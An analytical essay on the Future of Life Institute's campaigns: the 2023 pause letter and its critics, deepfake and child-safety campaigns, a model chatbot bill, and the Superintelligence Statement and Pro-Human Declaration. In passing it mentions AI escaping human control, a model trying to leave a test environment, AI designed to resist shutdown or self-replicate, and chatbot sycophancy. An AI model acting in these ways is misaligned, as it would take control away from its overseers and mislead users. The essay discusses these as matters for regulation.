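# The Future of Life Institute's campaigns on present AI harms and on superintelligence

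## The institute, the 2023 pause letter and the dispute over it

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, is a nonprofit that tries to steer powerful technologies, above all artificial intelligence (AI), away from large-scale disaster. It has staff in the United States and Europe. Its co-founders include Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who chairs it, and Anthony Aguirre, also a physicist, who is its chief executive. FLI is best known for warning that AI could wipe out humanity, but it also campaigns on existing harms, such as deepfakes and chatbots that hurt children. Since at least 2023, people who worry about AI have argued over whether the two kinds of warning help or hinder each other.

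A present-harm message is about damage that AI is already doing, such as deepfake abuse, lost jobs or harm to children. An extinction warning is about the possibility that AI could escape human control and kill or permanently disempower humanity. These warnings usually concern superintelligence, which is AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, argued that such a system could be deadly without being evil or conscious, if it were competent and had goals that differed from ours. Humans wiped out the West African black rhino without hating it, because they were cleverer and had other plans for its land and horns.

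FLI's money comes mostly from technology fortunes, and its critics have made an issue of this. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page names the programmer Vitalik Buterin as its largest donor "by far". He made an unconditional gift in 2021, part of which serves as an endowment. Elon Musk paid for FLI's first grant program soon after the founding, and the Musk Foundation gave it €3,531,696 in 2021. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* described the foundation as FLI's largest listed donor, which is misleading about FLI's funding as a whole. FLI says it takes no money from Big Tech or from any AI company, including Musk's. It also says Buterin has no role in its decisions, though one past donor, Jaan Tallinn, sits on its five-member board. Smaller sums came from funders close to the effective altruism movement. EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute*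 entry lists $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy and $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

The endowment lets FLI spend far more than it raises. It spent $46.2 million in 2025, more than half of it on grants to other charities. In 2024 it spent roughly $17 million, according to an older version of the *Finances* page. Spending on media and outreach rose from roughly $1.7 million, about a tenth of the 2024 total, to $5.8 million in 2025.

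### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) became famous for its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. FLI asked all AI labs to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include every key actor. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. Companies could keep selling products already on the market.

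FLI gave its reasons as four questions. It asked whether people should let AI fill the news and the internet with "propaganda and untruth", and whether they should hand every job to machines, even the satisfying ones. It also asked whether anyone should build "nonhuman minds" that could one day surpass and replace humans, and whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilization. The question about propaganda concerns a present harm. The one about jobs falls between a present harm and a future risk, since mass automation was still a forecast in 2023. The other two give the extinction warning in mild language. The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter, and "superintelligence" appears only in a book title in the footnotes.

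The policy requests are just as mixed. FLI wanted new regulatory authorities for AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, auditing and certification, liability for harm that AI causes, public funding for technical safety research, and institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption. It also wanted watermarking, both to help people tell real media from synthetic and to trace leaked models. FLI therefore combined the two messages from the start of its mass campaigning.

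But the letter's main demand, a pause on training bigger models, does nothing for an artist whose work a company has already scraped. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made this objection within days. According to Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023), they thought the letter dwelt on speculative threats and proposed nothing against misinformation, unpaid use of creative work or leaks of personal data. Their criticism is fair to the pause but too harsh on the rest of the letter, because its calls for watermarking and liability do bear on those problems. However, FLI asked for these measures "in parallel" with the pause, and few people remember the letter for them.

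By 31 March more than 1,800 people had signed, and by August 2026 the count on FLI's site was 31,810. Some early signatures were fake. Vice found the names of Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and of the Chinese president Xi Jinping on the list. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says that somebody shared the letter on social media before its planned release, and that people "incorrectly and maliciously" added others before FLI was ready to check the names. FLI then tightened the process and vouched for the names at the top. It also conceded that not all the real signatories fully agreed with the letter, so the total measures interest in the letter better than agreement with it.

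No lab paused. A month later, Tegmark wrote that neither OpenAI nor DeepMind had agreed to pause. When FLI released its Superintelligence Statement in October 2025, Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) described the earlier letter as a call that Silicon Valley "did not heed".

### The objection from the Stochastic Parrots authors

The most damaging criticism came from people FLI had cited. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the environmental impact and built-in biases of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. On 31 March 2023 they responded to the letter through DAIR, an AI ethics research institute.

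DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* begins with who is responsible for AI's harms. Its summary says these harms "are real and present" and follow from what people and corporations do when they deploy automated systems. FLI had written instead of "ever more powerful digital minds" that nobody could control. The statement argues that such language is itself harmful, because readers who imagine a mind behind a chatbot will trust its output too much and blame the machine for things its builders did.

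They agreed with a number of FLI's recommendations, including watermarking, and noted that they had made the same proposals in 2021, according to a passage in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. But they said "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the good parts. They wanted people to discuss the dangers of worker exploitation and mass data theft, synthetic media that reproduces oppression and pollutes public information, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

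The four also tied FLI to longtermism, the view that decisions made now should give heavy weight to the welfare of the enormous number of people who may live in the far future. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter put forward a narrative that "benefits the supporters of FLI", and added: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

They argued that because the race to build larger models is "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive", society has no duty to adapt to it. They wanted regulators to target those decisions through transparency, accountability and rules against exploitative labor.

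The weakest part of the argument is the claim about interests. Holding longtermist views gives someone unusual priorities, but not a stake in AI companies' profits. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reports that Tegmark laughed off the idea that Musk was using the letter to slow a competitor, and said that Musk had no part in drafting it. The charge of hype has weakened, because "human-competitive intelligence" is a much less contestable phrase now than it was in 2023. In testimony printed in the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Evidence* (2026), Aguirre pointed to AI that proves new theorems, writes complex code and passes nearly any human exam. The point about responsibility has held up best, since it doesn't depend on how capable the systems are.

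The four also objected to being cited. FLI had used their paper to support the letter's opening sentence, about the risks of AI "with human-competitive intelligence", although they had warned in that paper against inflating what these systems can do. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut objected too. She had co-written a paper arguing that existing AI could worsen existential dangers such as nuclear war and climate change by influencing people's decisions about them. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she told Reuters. Tegmark replied that a citation only means that the person endorses "that sentence", not the letter, but this doesn't answer much of the criticism, since the critics objected to the sentence itself.

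### Does one warning distract from the other?

The dispute over the letter involves a broader claim, the distraction claim, that extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms. *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI*, an essay that disputes the claim, collects several sharper versions of it from June 2023. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, described a "ghost story" that people were using "to hijack attention" from the problems regulation needs to solve. The AI accountability researcher Deborah Raji said that the "sci-fi narrative" distracts from tractable problems.

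This is a reason against extinction warnings only if attention is so scarce that a minister or journalist who takes up extinction drops another issue, and if that issue matters more than extinction risk. Researchers have since tested the first condition by experiment. The second depends on how likely one thinks the catastrophe is.

FLI mostly answered that work on present harms and work on superintelligence did not compete. In its FAQ, it called discrimination, misinformation, the concentration of economic power and damage to the environment "deeply concerning", listed laws and standards it had backed against them, and said that the challenges were "not mutually exclusive". In April 2023, Tegmark listed many present and near-term harms, from bias to mental health problems, and said he supported more focus on all of them. But he wrote that refusing to talk about superintelligence for fear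 of distraction is like refusing to talk about an incoming asteroid because it distracts from climate change, when "all other risks will stop mattering" if the asteroid hits.

The asteroid comparison works only for people who already believe that AI threatens human extinction, and the critics did not. Tegmark relied on a survey in which half of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction, but that will not persuade people who think such numbers are guesswork.

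The philosopher Huw Price tried to get around this in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a reply to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The argument also applies to the Stochastic Parrots statement on the pause letter. Price argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. A criminal court puts the burden of proof on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad, and by the same logic the burden here falls on whoever wants to dismiss the catastrophe. As a rough standard, Price holds that a technology that could kill everyone ought to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per ten million flights. On this view, a critic who is only fairly sure that AI will not escape control hasn't met the burden of proof.

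Philosophers call a familiar objection to this kind of reasoning Pascal's mugging: if tiny probabilities count, anyone can demand attention by describing a big enough disaster. Price answers that the probabilities experts give for AI are "very far from tiny". That answer relies on the disputed numbers, but the argument depends on them much less than Tegmark's does, because it requires only that we can't rule out a probability far smaller than 10%. The argument supports giving attention to extinction, but it doesn't establish how much, or whether the pause letter was a good way to ask for it. Price wants work on short-term and long-term risks together, since looking at only one would be "tying one hand behind our back".

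Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) examined the two camps in *Views on AI aren't binary* and reached a similar conclusion. They identified the likelihood of uncontrollable AI as one of the root disagreements and traced many others to it, including how far resources are zero-sum and whether people on the other side are arguing in good faith. They also found that both camps blame competitive pressure and weak accountability and support many of the same policies. This is consistent with the four critics having found their own proposals in the letter.

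### Three reasons for combining the messages

An organization may warn about both present AI harms and superintelligence for different reasons. It may want to earn trust by showing people that it is right about harms they can see before asking them to believe in one they can't, in which case the order of its messages matters. It may want allies, and for that it needs only a demand broad enough that a parent worried about chatbots and a researcher worried about extinction can both sign it. Or it may think that both dangers have the same cause, so it would be a mistake to separate them. Whether that reason holds depends on whether the same remedy works on both.

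In 2023 FLI claimed only that the two concerns were compatible. Its leaders said more to the Canadian committee in February 2026. When a member asked where lawmakers should begin, Tegmark said he would "start rather politically with child safety", because it was "so incredibly politically salient and winnable right now". He put American support at about 95% in both parties and called it the "Bernie to Bannon coalition", after the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. This strategy resembles the search for allies, but it relies mainly on legal precedent. Once the law requires companies to show that a chatbot doesn't raise the risk of suicide in children, legislators can add further tests, such as whether a system can teach terrorists to make bioweapons or could overthrow the government.

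Tegmark was proposing an order for legislation, which is different from the trust reason, although both begin with children. In his opening statement he went from AI girlfriends for 12-year-olds to superintelligence within a few sentences, and complained that it is legal to release either without a safety test. Nothing he said there amounts to a plan to win people's trust on one issue and then use it to persuade them on another.

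Aguirre explained the common cause to the committee by saying that the risk of AI is that it replaces humans in roles where a machine should not, first as therapists, companions and workers, then as decision-makers, and in the longer term replaces humanity altogether. The essay series *A Better Path for AI* makes the same argument, describing the races for attention, emotional attachment, automation and superintelligence as all races to replace people. Aguirre discussed the series in May 2026 on the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*.

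A chatbot that harms a lonely teenager and an AI that takes over the world may not be the same problem at different scales, since a company could fix the first and still build the second. But FLI's view that they share a cause has brought its language closer to that of its old critics on responsibility, where their case was strongest. Aguirre asked Canada for liability laws that hold users responsible for systems they meaningfully control, and hold developers and deployers jointly responsible where that control is inadequate or absent. He said responsibility is "never with AI systems themselves".

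## The campaigns on deepfakes and on children's safety

Since the pause letter, FLI's main campaigns on present harms have dealt with deepfakes and children's use of chatbots. Its campaign pages, ads and draft laws are good evidence of what it asked for, but they don't show whether the campaigns worked. They also reveal little about its motives, since a group worried only about children could publish the same bill as one worried only about extinction.

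### Deepfakes and supply-chain liability

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) launched the Campaign to Ban Deepfakes in February 2024, according to its *Combatting Deepfakes*. The coalition included the National Organization for Women, the women's rights group Equality Now, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the children's charity Plan International, along with a few AI safety groups. It is not clear that FLI was in charge, because ControlAI says in *Campaign against Deepfakes* that it "spearheaded" the coalition. ControlAI is a British nonprofit that now campaigns mainly against superintelligence. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, organized the open letter on deepfakes that came out the same month.

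The FLI press release *Artist Rights Alliance, Annie Lennox Speak Out with Ban Deepfakes Campaign* (Cumming, 2024) listed FLI as one of several members of the campaign's coalition. The coalition's main demand was liability "at every stage of the deepfake supply chain", including for AI companies. Supply-chain liability means holding everyone who makes a harmful product possible responsible for it, including the developer of the AI model.

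Suppose one company trains an image model and sells access to it. A second company uses the model to build an app that turns photographs of people into fake nudes. A student uploads a classmate's picture to the app, and a website hosts the result. If the law punishes only the student, other students can still use the app. According to an opinion piece in News From The States, Iowa's first AI laws took this approach, dealing with people who misused AI to make sexual images but not regulating the AI systems.

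If the website is liable too, it has a reason to take the picture down, though by then copies may be elsewhere. Making the app maker liable could put that app out of business, but a competitor can build another on the same model. Of the four, only the developer can take precautions that affect every app built on the model, such as training it to refuse such requests or cutting off customers who sell undressing apps. FLI therefore says that holding developers accountable deals with "the core cause of the problem".

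The proposal is harder to apply when a developer has published its model for anyone to download, because the developer can't cut off a customer or recall the model, and users can remove the safeguards. To write a workable law, lawmakers would have to specify which precautions are enough, or accept that some developers will stop publishing image models.

FLI connected deepfakes to larger dangers. In April 2024 Hamza Chaudhry, one of its policy specialists, published an op-ed titled "Humanity is one convincing deepfake away from a global catastrophe". The catastrophe it described came from people deceiving each other, with effects on democracy and national security, rather than from AI escaping control. An organization could join the coalition without holding any view on superintelligence. ControlAI describes the members as "chiefly outside the AI risk sphere", which fits the search for allies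 better than the other explanations for combining the messages.

### Protect What's Human

FLI's next large campaign on present harms, Protect What's Human, began on 9 February 2026. Hardin (2026) wrote in the announcement, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, that FLI could spend up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. That maximum is more than the $5.8 million FLI spent on all media and outreach in 2025. North Carolina's share was $1.2 million for television, streaming and online ads, according to Cardinal & Pine's *NC ad campaign calls for AI regulations to protect what's human* (2026).

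There were two 60-second ads. "Hands" shows farmers and carpenters at work and tells viewers that tools "never replaced the people who held them". It ends with the on-screen text "Protect what's human, regulate AI." Combs reported in *'Protect what's human'* that the other ad, about children, asks whether the next generation will have the friends, teachers and first dates that shaped their parents, and whether they will "be able to think for themselves".

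The published wording of the television ads is about work and family and mentions neither superintelligence nor extinction. Aguirre's interview with the local news outlet Cardinal & Pine carried the same message, but he also spoke of risks to "the human race as a whole" and said there was "a year or two to get a handle on things".

Megan Garcia was the campaign's best-known endorser. Her 14-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. She sued Google and the chatbot's maker, Character.AI, and the parties later settled out of court. In the launch announcement she said that the technology had invaded children's lives and that "we urgently need to put it back under human control before it's too late". She was talking about existing chatbots and about care coming from families, teachers and doctors instead of machines, though someone worried about superintelligence could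 have used the same words.

A month later, *Governor DeSantis Directs Florida State Agencies to Partner with Future of Life* (Hardin, 2026) announced that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, had told state agencies to work with FLI on a course to teach crisis counselors to recognize harm from chatbots and an online form on which anyone could report such harm to the state. The announcement linked these projects, which would place no requirements on AI companies, to the child-safety principles in FLI's new Pro-Human AI Declaration. It gave no launch date for either.

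### The Safe AI for Kids Act

FLI's most detailed request is its *Safe AI for Kids Act*, a model bill for state legislatures dated 24 July 2026. Garcia endorsed this too. It covers any chatbot open to the general public or to an audience likely to include minors, so it applies to ChatGPT as well as to apps that simulate a girlfriend.

Its central rule is that nobody may release such a chatbot until it has passed an independent safety evaluation. A state agency would write the standards and assign the evaluator, who could have no financial ties to the company. Companies would pay into a fund instead of paying the evaluator directly. The evaluator would attack the system's safeguards, pose as children of different ages and hold long conversations with it, because safeguards may fail only after many turns. The tests would cover mental health, physical harm, data practices, age-appropriate design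 and financial exploitation. The reports would be public. Companies would need a new evaluation every year and after any substantive change to the chatbot or its underlying model.

Operators, the companies that run the chatbots, would also have a duty of care toward minors, which would include putting safety ahead of engagement and revenue. The *Safe AI for Kids Act* would bar them from training models on minors' conversations and from optimizing a minor's chatbot for agreeableness or session length. They would have to interrupt every session once an hour to remind the user that the chatbot is an AI, and direct suicidal users to help. They could not keep anyone's conversations for more than a year, with narrow exceptions.

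The liability section goes furthest. It would impose strict liability, meaning that a developer or operator would have to pay for an injury its chatbot caused to a user even if it had taken all reasonable care and no safer design existed. Despite the bill's title, the section protects adults as well as children. A developer could not avoid liability by arguing that another company had distributed the chatbot or that the system "acted autonomously". Both the state's attorney general and injured families could sue. Civil penalties would start at a suggested $7,500 for a negligent violation and $50,000 for one that seriously harms a minor.

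### What the target states did

No state appears to have introduced FLI's bill by early December 2026, partly because Maine and Kentucky had ended their sessions in April. All five target states considered other bills on children and AI during the year, with mixed results.

Iowa passed a chatbot law, *Senate File 2417*, which applies from July 2027. It requires chatbot operators to tell minors that they are talking to an AI, refer suicidal users to crisis services and take reasonable steps against sexual content and simulated emotional dependence. FLI's bill has similar rules on most of these points. But Iowa's law requires no testing before release, allows no private lawsuits under the act and caps civil penalties at $500,000 per operator. It also provides that a model developer is not liable "solely because" somebody else built a chatbot on its model. In the deepfake example, that rule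 would shield the image model's developer from liability, which is nearly the opposite of what FLI wants for the supply chain.

The Iowa law also exempts voice assistants and chat features inside other kinds of software. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reported that technology companies were trying to write state rules that exempt some of their key products. Such companies might want exemptions like Iowa's, but that doesn't show who wrote them.

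Maine nearly passed a stricter law that would have kept minors away from chatbots with humanlike features. The CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, opposed the bill as a sweeping restriction that would create legal uncertainty. LegiScan's *ME LD2162* records votes of 104–43 for the bill in the House and 20–14 in the Senate. As an emergency measure, the bill needed the support of two-thirds of all senators in a final vote, but it died when the legislature adjourned without holding that vote. Maine did enact a narrower law on AI in mental health services.

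In Kentucky, a bill on social media and AI companions passed the House 96–0 and died in a Senate committee. Michigan's Senate voted 20–17 to pass *2025 Senate Bill 760*, on companion chatbots, and sent it to a House committee. North Carolina's Senate passed a social media and AI safety bill in June, according to Bill Sponsor's *North Carolina House Bill 301*, and returned it to the House.

None of this is evidence that FLI's ads changed a vote. Legislatures across the country were working on the same subject, and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, counted nearly 100 state chatbot bills by August 2026. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* also lists eight states that, like California, took up crisis-referral rules. FLI launched its ads in only one of those eight, Iowa.

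### Objections to the rules for children

ITIF accepts that chatbots have contributed to some children's deaths and supports crisis referrals, parental controls and more research. It opposes many of the other rules legislators have proposed. It doesn't discuss FLI's bill by name, so whether each objection applies to the bill depends on the bill's text.

Two of the objections don't apply to FLI's bill, which neither bans minors from chatbots nor requires age checks. ITIF argues that age checks for all users invade adults' privacy, and that bans cut children off from useful support. Under the bill, a company counts as knowing that a user is a minor if, for example, the user gives a birthday or mentions being in high school.

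The objection to duties of care is much stronger. ITIF thinks "harm" is so vague that companies facing lawsuits would block helpful conversations about suicide, eating disorders or sexuality. FLI's bill lists the harms in more detail, but its strict liability increases the incentive to block such conversations. A company that would have to pay even after taking every reasonable precaution has a good reason to avoid the subject, and a lonely teenager might then get only a hotline number. ITIF also doubts the value of disclosures, which it expects users to click through like cookie banners. FLI's hourly reminder, which users must dismiss, seems open to the same objection.

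ITIF is less convincing on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. It objects that the term is too broad to regulate, and cites a study in *Science* showing that people prefer sycophantic models even when the advice is bad. That finding seems to support FLI's case, because if children like bad advice when it flatters them, a company competing for their time will supply it. FLI's rule also partly avoids the definition problem, because it restricts what a company optimizes for without requiring anyone to judge individual replies.

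FLI's closest thing to a general reply is Aguirre's comparison with medicines. He told Cardinal & Pine that a drug company has to find out whether a new drug makes people suicidal before selling it, while for a new AI system "nobody knows whether it increases suicidal ideation". His co-founder Meia Chita-Tegmark later made a stronger claim in the Florida announcement, saying that evidence shows "again and again" that these systems lead to suicidal thoughts. Both can be right, since individual cases can exist without anybody knowing how common they are, but Aguirre's version is the better argument for testing. ITIF also says that the effects are under-researched, but it concludes that Congress should fund studies and legislators should not rush, while FLI concludes that companies should not release the product yet. As with Price's argument about extinction, the disagreement is largely about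 who has the burden of proof.

### Which duties would reach a much stronger system?

Tegmark told the Canadian committee that child-safety laws could set a precedent for testing AI systems for bioweapon and loss-of-control risks. Readers can check the bill to see how far its duties would already require such tests.

The bill's rule on developer liability would partly help with more advanced AI, and it would be useful to have in place before AI systems act more independently. The developer of a model far more capable than today's would be liable for injuries to users of any public chatbot built on it, and could not use the model's unexpected behavior as a defense. But strict liability under the bill protects only users. If a chatbot helped someone make a bioweapon, the victims could sue only if the company had also violated one of the bill's other duties. Liability is in any case a weak deterrent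 against human extinction, which would leave nobody to sue, and against disasters that cause more damage than the company can pay for.

Testing before release is the closest in form to what many people want for dangerous AI, which is an independent evaluator with the power to block a release. A legislature could add bioweapons to the list of tests, but none of the five areas currently includes bioweapons, cyberattacks or attempts to escape human control. A bigger gap is that testing is required only before public release. A company could train a superintelligence and use it internally for a year without an evaluation, and some of the worst accidents might happen during that time.

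Incident reporting contributes least. Operators would publish yearly figures on crisis referrals and safety changes but would have no duty to report single incidents, and Florida relies on the public to fill in a form reporting harm from companion apps. Neither the figures nor the form would reveal that a model had tried to get out of a laboratory's test environment. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly applies more directly to the leading AI companies because it defines child-safety risks in terms of a frontier developer's model, but the risk counts only when the model is part of a chatbot that the developer runs. The rules on advertising, data retention and hourly reminders have no obvious bearing on extinction.

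FLI seems to recognize the gap in the children's bill, because it has written a separate federal bill for the larger dangers. The *AI Threat Prevention Act*, dated 4 December 2026, deals with cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and systems that evade human control. It would require independent testing before such systems are "used or deployed", which should cover use inside a company, and would ban the most dangerous ones. Chaudhry, who wrote the deepfake op-ed, also wrote this bill.

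### ControlAI and the online creators

ControlAI lists the deepfake campaign as running from December 2023 to June 2024. Since March 2025 it has promoted a plan to stop superintelligence, citing the danger of human extinction. FLI, by contrast, has continued to campaign on both subjects.

FLI and ControlAI also pay for online videos. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that FLI has funded 30 projects by creators who make content about AI safety, and that it plans to spend $100,000 a month. At that rate, it would spend $1.2 million in a year, the same as the ads in North Carolina alone cost. Some videos backed by AI safety groups leave out the direst forecasts and cover how fast AI is improving or odd behavior by existing systems. One of ControlAI's collaborations had a blunter title, "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing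 You". One paid YouTube collaboration got 1.6 million views, compared with just over 8,000 for everything on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026.

ControlAI's turn from deepfakes to superintelligence looks more like the trust strategy than anything FLI has done, since it went from a harm people could see to one they couldn't. But before its deepfakes campaign, in November 2023, ControlAI was already campaigning against exemptions in the EU's AI Act for foundation models, the large models on which companies build chatbots and other products. It may simply have decided by 2025 that superintelligence was more urgent. By its own count, 64 British legislators had backed its policy on deepfakes, and it would be useful to know how many of them later supported its campaign against superintelligence.

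## The Superintelligence Statement, the Pro-Human Declaration and who signed them

FLI wrote texts that people with different worries could sign together, whereas ControlAI moved from present harms to superintelligence. FLI released the Superintelligence Statement on 22 October 2025 and the Pro-Human AI Declaration on 4 March 2026. The Statement consists of one demand and a list of reasons for it. The Declaration includes nearly the same demand among its 33 principles.

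### One demand and many reasons

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until the work has "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably". This target is narrower than the pause letter's, which covered anything more powerful than GPT-4, but the prohibition has no end date.

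The two conditions address different fears. If scientists agreed that they could keep a superintelligence under control, that would satisfy the first condition, even though the superintelligence could still put most people out of work. The second condition would let the public refuse it anyway, so people who have never worried about extinction also have a reason to sign.

FLI didn't specify who would judge the consensus or how anyone would measure public support. Companies might also try to manufacture that support. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. He remembers hearing at the company that "we need to sell the public on AGI" (artificial general intelligence) so that people would let OpenAI build it.

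The Statement's preamble lists concerns about "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment", losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, national security risks, and "even potential human extinction". A union official can sign because of the first concern and an AI researcher because of the last. FLI's stated purpose was to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, so that each opponent knows about the others. Tegmark told the Associated Press that he wanted to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until the US government steps in (O'Brien, 2025, *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*). It hardly matters for that purpose whether the signatories share the same reasons.

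In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that, unlike FLI's, gave only one reason for concern, extinction, and didn't ask anyone to stop doing anything. It called reducing the risk "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war" (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, but neither signed FLI's.

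### Who signed the Statement

The AI scientists on the list include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Steve Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed, as did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. FLI's launch release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, also names the retired admiral and former Joint Chiefs of Staff chairman Mike Mullen, the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, the papal AI adviser Paolo Benanti, and Prince Harry and Meghan. O'Brien described the presence of Bannon and Beck as an attempt to appeal to Donald Trump's movement while Trump's staff were trying to reduce limits on AI.

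Some signatories added notes, which differ widely. Russell wrote that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures on a technology that, according to its developers, has a significant chance of causing human extinction. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt asked whether AI needs to "groom our kids, turn us all into slop junkies" and make fortunes from ads, and wrote that this is what big technology companies mean by superintelligence.

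A chatbot that grooms children can fall far short of what FLI means by superintelligence, and the prohibition wouldn't cover it. Gordon-Levitt seems to have signed an extinction-related demand largely because of present harms. Supporters also disagree about the word "ban", which Tegmark used in the release when he said that experts "want to ban" superintelligence. A signature shows that someone agrees with the text, but not that they share FLI's reasons or would lobby for a law.

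About nine in ten of the Superintelligence Statement's signatures came within the first ten days. CyberScoop's *Open letter calls for prohibition on superintelligent AI, highlighting growing mainstream concern* reported more than 700 signatories at the release on 22 October 2025, and FLI was announcing more than 15,000 by that evening. FLI's October newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, put the total at almost 65,000, despite its title. By July 2026 the total was 71,390, more than twice that of the pause letter. This included 5,000 people who had signed through Ekō, an online campaign group.

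FLI also quoted several people on the Statement's website who had not signed it. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* names Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk, Mustafa Suleyman (then head of Microsoft AI) and David Sacks (then the White House's AI czar). Tegmark had written to the chief executives of all the major American AI developers, but he didn't expect them to sign because they were "so stuck in this race to the bottom". According to FLI's newsletter, those who did sign include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as Peng Zhang, the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI.

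### The meeting in New Orleans

FLI and its allies drafted the Pro-Human AI Declaration in a series of workshops and finished it at a closed meeting in a New Orleans hotel. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that about 90 people came and that none knew who else was coming until they walked in. They met under Chatham House rules, which let participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. The group included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives and progressive organizers.

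The meeting almost certainly took place from 26 to 28 January 2026, the dates on the Future of Life Institute's conference page, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), although Nguyen dates it to early January. Ekō's petition page, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), also dates the text to 28 January.

FLI invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs FLI's Futures Program, told Nguyen that this was "a very deliberate design choice", because corporate interests had come to dominate other conferences she attended. FLI had taken the opposite approach in 2017, when it drew up 23 principles for AI research at a conference in Asilomar, California. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind endorsed them. Aguirre said some of FLI's former colleagues now ran large corporations and were trying to build human-level AI before their rivals.

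Even the least popular principle in the Declaration had the approval of 94% of attendees. But FLI chose the guests and left out the people most likely to object, and a principle that divided the guests would probably not have made the final text. The range of guests is more impressive than the percentage. The conference page lists people from the American Civil Liberties Union and the conservative Heritage Foundation, Megan Garcia, and the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction. It also lists Colin McGlynn of the progressive group Demand Progress, which regards the tension between "AI Ethics" and "AI Safety" as "counterproductive for both sides".

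### Where superintelligence fits among the principles

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has five themes: keeping humans in charge, preventing the concentration of power, protecting parts of human life such as childhood and family, preserving people's liberty, and holding AI companies accountable. The published text contains 33 principles, the number given in FLI's press release, Hardin's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026). The newspaper Dawn reported 34, probably because the version on the conference page includes a principle about honesty twice.

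The prohibition on superintelligence is third on the list, under keeping humans in charge. It differs from the Statement's by one word that could matter. The Statement requires a consensus that development "will" be done safely, while the Declaration requires only a consensus that it "can" be. If scientists agreed that a safe method existed but doubted that any company would use it, their consensus would meet the Declaration's condition but not the Statement's.

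Another principle in the same group rules out AI designed so that it can copy itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. This rule may affect companies sooner, because a developer could break it long before it had a superintelligence.

Most of the Declaration is about matters closer to ordinary life, and it never uses the word "extinction". It says companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment and must test chatbots before release for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts, a demand that FLI later turned into its model bill for the states. It would make developers and deployers liable for defects and inadequate safety controls. One principle combines FLI's two messages by calling for criminal penalties for executives responsible either for prohibited systems aimed at children or for systems that cause catastrophic harm.

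The principles give less attention to work than to children. They call for AI's benefits to be shared broadly and for democratic support before AI transforms work, but they don't mention wages, unions or bargaining. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the largest American union federation, added a supplement to fill the gap. The supplement supports "the spirit" of the principles, says that work must be central to AI policy and lists eight policies of its own, beginning with labor rights and collective bargaining. It also says that AI "does not supersede" the knowledge and experience many jobs require, which is hard to reconcile with FLI's warning that companies are close to building something that could replace every worker.

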